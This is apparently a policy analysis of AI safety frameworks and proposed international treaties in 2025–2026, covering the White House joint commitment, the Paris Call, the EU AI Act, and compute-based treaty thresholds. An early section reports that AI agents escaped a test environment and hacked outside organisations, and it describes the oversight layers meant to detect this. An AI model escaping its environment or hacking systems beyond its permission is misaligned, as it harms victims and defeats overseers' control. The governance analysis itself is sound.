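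Two leading AI companies have loosened their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it dropped that promise as a unilateral commitment, arguing that it would not help for one company to stop while others carried on. Both changes reflect a worry about competitors that are not bound by the same limits, and they show that a framework does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it.

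### The Joint Commitment of 29 September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In September several heads of AI companies called for slower development.

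President Trump then invited the companies to the White House, where he and six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The government and the companies released the one-page text together, but it is mostly a statement of what the companies believe. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control:

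- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

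In a case like OpenAI's in July, the first layer should detect that the agents have left the test environment. The internal team and then the auditor should already have tested the detection system. If all three missed the problem, the board committee would have to find out why. But none of the layers requires the company to send these reports to the government, the victim of the hack or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method.

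The document's wording is weaker than many accounts suggest. Republic World wrote that it "mandates" the four layers, but the companies wrote only that they "believe each company should implement" them. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments says government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from an agreement with a company, because nobody can show that the company has broken a commitment worded that way. The companies used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices.

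The closing lines are somewhat firmer: the signatories add that their companies "are committed to doing this". That wording may matter in law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might penalise a company that broke a public promise. The commission would have a stronger case over a commitment than over a belief. So far this is only a possibility, and Trump called the accord "morally binding".

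The Cato Institute liked the accord's flexibility but saw gaps in it. A new company could develop frontier AI without having signed, and smaller firms had no part in writing rules that courts might later treat as the industry's standard. The text also does not specify what the government may do if a company's controls are poor.

The US government already has other ways to act. It used export controls in mid-2026, when Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

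The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. This wording is vaguer than the 2023 commitments, which companies were to follow until regulation replaced them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

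President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video, for the next agreement. The text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It also covers warnings about serious incidents and the responsibilities of developers.

According to Global News, the signatories plan a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format so that people can compare models. This would address one of Wang and colleagues' main complaints, though companies could leave out sensitive information. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down. However, the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French safety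 group CeSIA objected that the text lacked enforcement power, and it sets no shared limits on risk.

Reports differ on who signed the Paris Call. The most complete list, in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), names six states (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Global News also names Japan. This may be a mistake, made because Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting, but Japan could also have joined, since the call was open to new supporters. Libnanews counts only seven companies, possibly because it counted those at the meeting.

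The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but did not sign for the United States. Google and Meta, which had signed the American text six weeks earlier, stayed out. Of the leading developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all four texts:

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
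| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to document their models. The law presumes that the most powerful models, those trained with more than a certain amount of computation, carry systemic risk. Companies that offer such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

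The law sets out these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Independent experts wrote the code for the European Commission after consulting about a thousand participants, including the companies. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the law. One that doesn't sign has to show this another way. The code calls for a safety framework from developers of the most powerful models, much as the Seoul commitments did, but a public authority can now examine the framework.

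Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain subject to the law, whereas a tanker owner could avoid TOVALOP's obligations by not joining.

The Commission could not fine these companies during the first year the law applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

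Some critics want governments to use these powers rather than start new negotiations. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued that a worldwide agreement would take years, while companies carried on as before. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws and hold developers liable. Enforcement could start much sooner than a treaty, but the EU can enforce its laws only against companies that do business there.

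### The Council of Europe's convention and American law

The first convention on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council members, have ratified it. In its first year it gained more signatures but too few ratifications to take effect.

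The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence would not replace the companies' commitments even if it were in force. It deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no tests for frontier models. Parties must apply its rules to public authorities, but can either apply them directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in other ways. The convention does not cover national defence.

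The US Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release. The Cato Institute found that some proposals in Congress shared the Joint Commitment's combination of internal controls and outside checks. It preferred the voluntary version because companies could choose auditors without a government licence. That would keep the system flexible, but a company could also choose an auditor it expected to be lenient.

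Some US states have gone further, making part of the promise that companies first made voluntarily in Seoul binding without a treaty. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, the largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company may loosen its framework, but must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

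### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has so far produced advice and discussion on AI, but no rules. In 2024 its members negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that led to a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations Foundation (2026), a charity that supports the UN, sees this as evidence that states can agree about AI, although agreeing to set up forums for discussion is much easier than agreeing on limits for companies.

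Shortly before the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the 40-member panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they needed until it was too late to act. Its first thematic brief followed in September, according to Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

Few people in Geneva expected a treaty soon. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, considered binding global rules essentially unachievable in the present political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE thought a treaty would be difficult to reach before the next dialogue in 2027.

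The UN also launched a commission in Geneva to widen access to AI and build trust in it. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Campaign groups protested that they have no seats. The commission cannot make rules, so the companies' presence matters less than it would in treaty talks.

Officials expected more from technical standards. The telecommunications agency adopted a standard for testing general-purpose models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy is leading efforts to turn it into a working evaluation system. Such standards are voluntary, but a company may need to meet them to win customers or enter a market.

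### Who signed the call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capabilities.

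Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the call does not start negotiations or specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call.

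The official list at the launch had 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

| Group | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU members | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain |
| Other European states | Iceland, Moldova, Norway |
| Asia, the Middle East and Oceania | Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
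| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America | Canada |
| EU institution | European Commission |

Ursula von der Leyen signed as the Commission's president, but her signature did not commit the 19 EU members that had not signed themselves. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The statement was open to further signatures, so another state may have joined overnight, or the count may have included the Commission twice. The Straits Times gave the right total but called Singapore the only Asian country to sign, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were also on the list.

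Few developing states took part. Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Group of 77, but only Kenya and South Africa are lower-income states. According to the UK government, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a 2023 summit in Britain. Of these four, only Kenya signed the new call, and none was on Stanciuc's list of states that signed the Paris Call in November.

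### The United States, China and India

The United States rejects international control of AI. On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country opposed any "globalist scheme" for it, as Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the Security Council of AI's dangers the following day. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States would not accept centralised international control, according to The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The companies therefore expressed more alarm than their government was willing to act on through the UN.

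The American government has been more willing to deal with China directly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two sides agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dialogue for November. The arrangement could help in an emergency, but it places no safety duties on companies.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, and a Chinese vice-minister attended the summit, according to BusinessLIVE (2023). China did not sign the September call or the Paris Call. But it does regulate AI domestically, requiring companies to register algorithms and label AI-generated content. It also supports a central role for the UN and has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Many developing states find this approach attractive, partly because China presents AI as part of their right to develop.

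India also signed neither text. The Indian Express column, by a technology policy adviser, urged India to join any open framework but to support oversight only if it gets fair access to computing power and models. This recommendation is not government policy. The September call includes little detail on how poorer countries would gain such access, beyond help with scientific expertise and evaluation and a general wish not to widen the gap.

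Britain had also stayed out of the September call, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The United States, China and India are G20 members, but most developing states are not.

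## What the earlier cases suggest for AI safety frameworks

Governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty that would make AI companies' safety frameworks binding, so the earlier cases can only suggest how one might come about or fail. The arguments drawn from them concern when companies want binding rules, what a voluntary period is good for, how a code should end and how long treaties take. Each argument has at least one serious weakness, and those not attributed to a named author are inferences from shipping, oil, pesticides and the other fields.

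### Companies that want their competitors bound

The oil companies in CRISTAL had a reason to accept a treaty, since it would make outsiders pay too. AI companies could come to the same view if following a safety framework takes money or time, competitors without one use that advantage to win customers, and a treaty would bind those competitors on terms the careful companies can accept.

The costs and the competition seem real. OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to less careful competitors when they loosened their frameworks. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

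It is much less clear that a treaty would bind the right competitors, who include companies in China and developers anywhere who publish their models for download. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even if China paused too, they think the next developer would need only a couple of years to catch up. The Indian Express points out that Chinese models with downloadable weights already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, where rules for Western developers cannot reach them.

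The Civil Liability Convention solved this problem by barring tankers without proof of insurance from member states' ports, whatever flag they flew. A government can similarly set conditions for companies that sell AI services in its market, as the European Union does. But users can download a model without any such check, and its developer may do no business in the country.

AI companies can also respond to competition by weakening their frameworks, which is quicker than lobbying for a treaty. They are more likely to want a treaty if a law at home already stops them from weakening their frameworks. European pesticide exporters were in a similar position after 1992, and developers covered by the EU's AI Act may be in it now.

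### Frameworks as a trial

Governments learned from the voluntary pesticide procedure that many importing states would not answer notices, and the treaty allowed for this. Safety frameworks could serve as a similar trial if nobody yet knows which limits on AI are effective, if the companies' experience would show it, and if governments can see that experience. Finke proposes something close to this. AI companies already state conditions that must be met before they release a model, and Finke wants them to work out which conditions would be enough to make further development safe. A treaty could then adopt those conditions.

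However, each company chooses which dangers to test for, how to test and what to publish. The pesticide trial produced poor data even though UN agencies ran it, and AI companies would be running their own trial. An experiment that Finke describes shows how much the result can depend on the test. Developers gave well-rewarded testers a fixed time to make an AI system produce harmful output. Over 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases, though testers got harmful output in many of them. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

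*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also points out that tests for known dangers do not find the ones nobody has thought of, and proposes limits on computing power instead because it is easier to measure. If governments want to learn from the frameworks, they could at least agree on a few measurements in advance and have outsiders collect them. The repository planned under the Paris Call would help if its standard format includes results that companies would rather leave out.

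### Saying when a code ends

CRISTAL's contract named the treaty that would end it, and AI companies could write a similar clause. The case for one is that a code without an end date can become a permanent substitute for law, that naming a successor shows governments what the companies would accept, and that companies that really expect regulation lose little by saying so. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, worried that summits and voluntary commitments were becoming a spectacle in place of enforceable rules. The UN's work on cyber-security is a discouraging precedent. Its expert group first met in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The permanent body now responsible for the subject still has no binding rules, according to The Indian Express.

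When the oil companies wrote CRISTAL in 1971, governments were about to adopt the Fund Convention, but AI companies have no comparable treaty to name as the end point of their frameworks. A promise to follow a framework "until an international treaty takes effect" would mean little if no treaty came, and it could let a company exchange a strict framework for a weak treaty. A company could instead commit to its framework until a specific condition is met, for example until its home country's law requires outside auditors to check the same tests.

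The clause would also have to deal with countries that have no such law, or people there could lose protection immediately, as victims of oil spills did when the tanker schemes closed. A stated end also doesn't bind companies very tightly. CRISTAL continued for 19 years past its own, so its clause was more useful as a sign of what the companies expected than as a deadline.

### Years to entry into force

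A treaty can also arrive too late. Governments take years to bring one into force, the industry changes in the meantime, and the text still describes the industry as it was. The liner convention, for example, did not cover the alliances that the biggest lines formed in the 1990s. AI is changing faster than shipping did. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, from a research group that tracks the industry, reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The table shows how much it would grow at that pace over the time each earlier treaty needed:

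| Convention | From adoption to entry into force | Growth in new AI computing capacity over the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1 year 9 months | 5 times |
| Air crashes | 4 years 5 months | 60 times |
| Pesticides | 5 years 5 months | 150 times |
| Oil spills (Civil Liability Convention) | 5 years 7 months | 170 times |
| Liner shipping | 9 years 6 months | 6,500 times |
| Ship recycling | 16 years 1 month | Nearly 3 million times |

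No industry could keep growing at this rate for as long as the bottom rows assume, so those rows are not forecasts. But capacity would grow fivefold even in the time counted for the tobacco treaty, which excludes the two and a half years of formal negotiations before its adoption.

Negotiators can reduce the problem by leaving technical details out of the main text. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the amount of computation that triggers extra duties without going back to the full Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a similar power, along with an expert panel that would adjust the limit when new models reach the same performance with less computation. States can also apply a treaty's rules voluntarily while they wait for ratifications, as they did with pesticides from 1998. Part of the delay comes from the threshold negotiators choose for a treaty to take effect.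 The tobacco, pesticide and air treaties needed only a certain number of states to ratify, while the two slowest treaties also required those states to represent a certain share of the industry.

### A threshold based on computing power

An AI treaty might still need a share requirement, because otherwise fifty states with hardly any data centres could bring it into force without binding any frontier developer. Computing power would be the obvious measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India's share at 1.6 per cent. That leaves about 16 per cent for everyone else, including the European Union, Japan and the Gulf states.

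A state can block the treaty by staying out if all the others together fall short of the threshold. On these figures, the United States alone could block any threshold above 28 per cent, China only one above 90 per cent, and India only one above 98 per cent. Together, the United States and China could block any threshold above 18 per cent.

| Share required | Only the United States stays out | Only China stays out | Both stay out |
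|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | Takes effect | Takes effect | Takes effect if nearly all others join |
| 25 per cent, as for liner shipping | Takes effect if China and nearly all others join | Takes effect | Blocked |
| 40 per cent, as for ship recycling | Blocked | Takes effect | Blocked |
| 95 per cent | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

With a threshold of 25 per cent, other countries could bring the treaty into force without the United States, but with only three percentage points to spare. Any group of them with more than three points could therefore stop it by staying out too. This margin may not last, because the United States took about 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, and if its total share rose to that level, it could block the treaty alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, however, projects that countries other than the United States will have about 31 per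 cent by 2031. Negotiators could fix the shares at one date, as they did with the 1973 shipping tables, but then computing power that poorer states added later would not count towards the threshold.

They would also have to decide which country to attribute computing power to. Five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, wherever the chips were located. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, that China gets about 24 per cent of its computing power by remote access to data centres abroad, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. If a Chinese developer rents chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia, those chips could be attributed to Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership or China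 by use.

Estimates of China's share of AI chips also depend on the method used. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18 per cent of AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent by performance. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which counted clusters of chips in May 2025, gave China 15 per cent.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the smuggled chips had as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Its middle figure of 660,000 was about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so the range is roughly 1 to 7 per cent. That uncertainty is larger than the margin in the 25 per cent example. China would have to declare these chips for them to be counted, even though the export controls were meant to keep them out.

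### What developing states could bargain with

The Group of 77 could probably win a General Assembly vote to negotiate an AI treaty, as it did for liner shipping in 1972. But if the treaty could take effect only after countries with enough computing power had joined, the group's members could do little to meet that threshold. Without the threshold, the treaty could take effect while the United States and China ignored it. A majority would therefore have more influence over the treaty's content than over whether it bound the main developers.

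Most developing states have limited power as markets. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts internet use at 37 per cent in Africa and 67 per cent worldwide. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that a country with no data centres, no documentation and a small share of a provider's sales may have nobody it can hold to account. If one company trains a model, another documents it and a third sells it, each can say the duty belongs to someone else. Acting together would help these states. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a common AI strategy in 2024, but the strategy is not binding.

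Data is also a weak bargaining tool. Okolo and Raji stress that the training data of prominent models often underrepresents poorer countries, so companies may want more text and speech in those countries' languages. But a government cannot take data back once a company has copied it, and a company that never gets the data can still sell its model elsewhere.

Minerals and manufacturing matter more for some countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 inputs and records which countries and territories supply them. The United States and China supply inputs at most stages, while many countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia supply a few at one or two stages. Vietnamese companies supply one input, but factories and other operations in Vietnam supply four, including chip assembly and testing. Vietnam's government does not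 necessarily control these four.

A mineral exporter would have leverage only if buyers could not find its product elsewhere, and an embargo would also hurt customers who had nothing to do with AI. Some governments may not know what leverage they have, since a third of the 137 inputs appear in none of the 117 policy documents that the Cambridge researchers reviewed.

A few developing states are in a stronger position because they host data centres. A host government can inspect a data centre or refuse it electricity, and both American owners and Chinese users depend on sites in Southeast Asia. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

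This resembles the position of India and Bangladesh in ship recycling, but the hosts depend on chips from abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The United States could therefore cut off a host's supply if it asked for too much, while shipowners had no comparable power over the recycling yards.

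### Prior consent for an online service

Developing states won the right to refuse pesticide imports, and a similar procedure for AI would give them a government to hold to account. Suppose the parties to a treaty listed AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks without human help, and Kenya refused them. The American government would then have to stop its companies from supplying such systems to customers in Kenya. If a company supplied them anyway, Kenya could complain to the American government instead of pursuing a company that had no office in Kenya.

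Customs officers can't stop an online service at the border, but the company that runs it can use accounts, payments and network addresses to get some idea of where its customers are. It could easily refuse a contract with a Kenyan bank or ministry. Individuals would be harder to block, because they can disguise their location or use a foreign app that passes their questions to the same model.

The American rule of November 2026 shows that a government can at least write a permission system for remote services that covers large customers. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres must also check who owns or controls their customers. But here the supplier's government gives permission and can withhold physical chips from a data centre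 that disobeys. Kenya, by contrast, would have to rely on the American government to enforce a Kenyan decision.

The procedure could not work for models with downloadable weights. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them, so the only way to respect one country's refusal would be to withhold the weights from everyone. The procedure would also have to be much faster than the one for pesticides, which can take more than a year, because the developer might have replaced the model by then. Listing dangerous abilities instead of particular models would help, but someone would still have to test each new model for them.

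### Where the comparison breaks down

The liner, oil-spill and pesticide treaties regulated trades that had little effect on the balance of military power. In most of the older cases, home states defended what their companies wanted, so governments could change their position when the industry did. AI may have a large effect on military power, and a government that believes this could refuse a treaty even if all its AI companies asked for one. Negotiators could exclude military uses from a treaty, as the Council of Europe's convention does with national defence, but that would leave some of the most dangerous uses outside it.

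AI also has very few producers. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. With so few companies to watch, compliance should be easier to monitor than it was for some 360 liner conferences. But a treaty would then depend on the few governments that control those companies, and the United States has less need of one because it can already use export controls without other countries' agreement.

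Verification is also harder. Public registers list the tonnage of ships, and an oil slick is visible from the air, but training a dangerous model may look like any other work in a data centre. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compared two independent estimates of the country's total compute, which nearly matched at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, but it presents only the order of magnitude as reliable. The difficulty of verification is a bigger obstacle to a limit on training than to a treaty on safety frameworks, for which inspectors would mostly need access to companies' tests and records.

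### Proposals modelled on arms control

Many writers compare AI with nuclear weapons instead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that do so and lists the usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful despite such differences, because it supplies concepts, points to likely failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The same defence applies to a comparison with liner conferences.

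The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. One work in the review attributes the Soviet Union's rejection of the plan to a belief that it would preserve American dominance. The same work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons from spreading. If so, China is unlikely to accept an AI treaty that preserves the American lead.

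The most detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, which is slightly less than several near-frontier models of 2025 used.
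- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- States also restrict research that would make AI more capable without extra computing power.

The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limits on training. An H100 at half its rated speed performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone could hide a small training run on these chips, but a forbidden run would be slow.

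Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful technology and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not exist. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern it. Other states with special leverage might join the council, and the rest could receive security and access to AI for permitted uses. Developing states would therefore have much less influence than they had in Geneva in 1974.

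"Chips for Peace", one of the works that Hatz reviews, would have member states regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold chips from countries that stay out. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) suggests a treaty organisation that deals only with catastrophic risks and leaves out human rights and other values on which states disagree. Companies would be members, and governments could veto the organisation's basic standards. Including companies would suit an industry whose knowledge governments need, such as tanker shipping, but it would be a mistake if AI companies behaved like cigarette companies.

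These proposals rest on different views of how far chips can be controlled. Bayer thinks an international body is effective only when it controls a bottleneck, and that computing power is too broad to be one because others can create, steal or copy it. Scher and colleagues rely on chips being expensive, specialised and made by very few companies. TSMC's position supports them on new chips, but the smuggling estimates suggest Bayer is right to worry about chips already sold.

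### How an agreement would end

Finke asks when states should lift an agreed limit on AI. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey sets out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a single state can leave. A limit on AI training needs criteria for ending it, because a permanent limit would also block the benefits of safe systems.

Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO members and China, and compares several possible conditions for relaxing its limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. A period without serious incidents is also easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident, and a safe period under the limit would not prove that AI would be safe without it. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope would be the most accurate test, but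 experts do not agree on how to measure it.

The recommendation is to set the limit first and decide the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave after an extraordinary event with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. States leaving the liner convention had to wait a year.

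This plan lets the limit take effect before scientists agree on what counts as safe. But any party that wants the limit to lapse could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Negotiators could prevent this by keeping the limit in place until a large majority voted to end it, although some states might then refuse to join.
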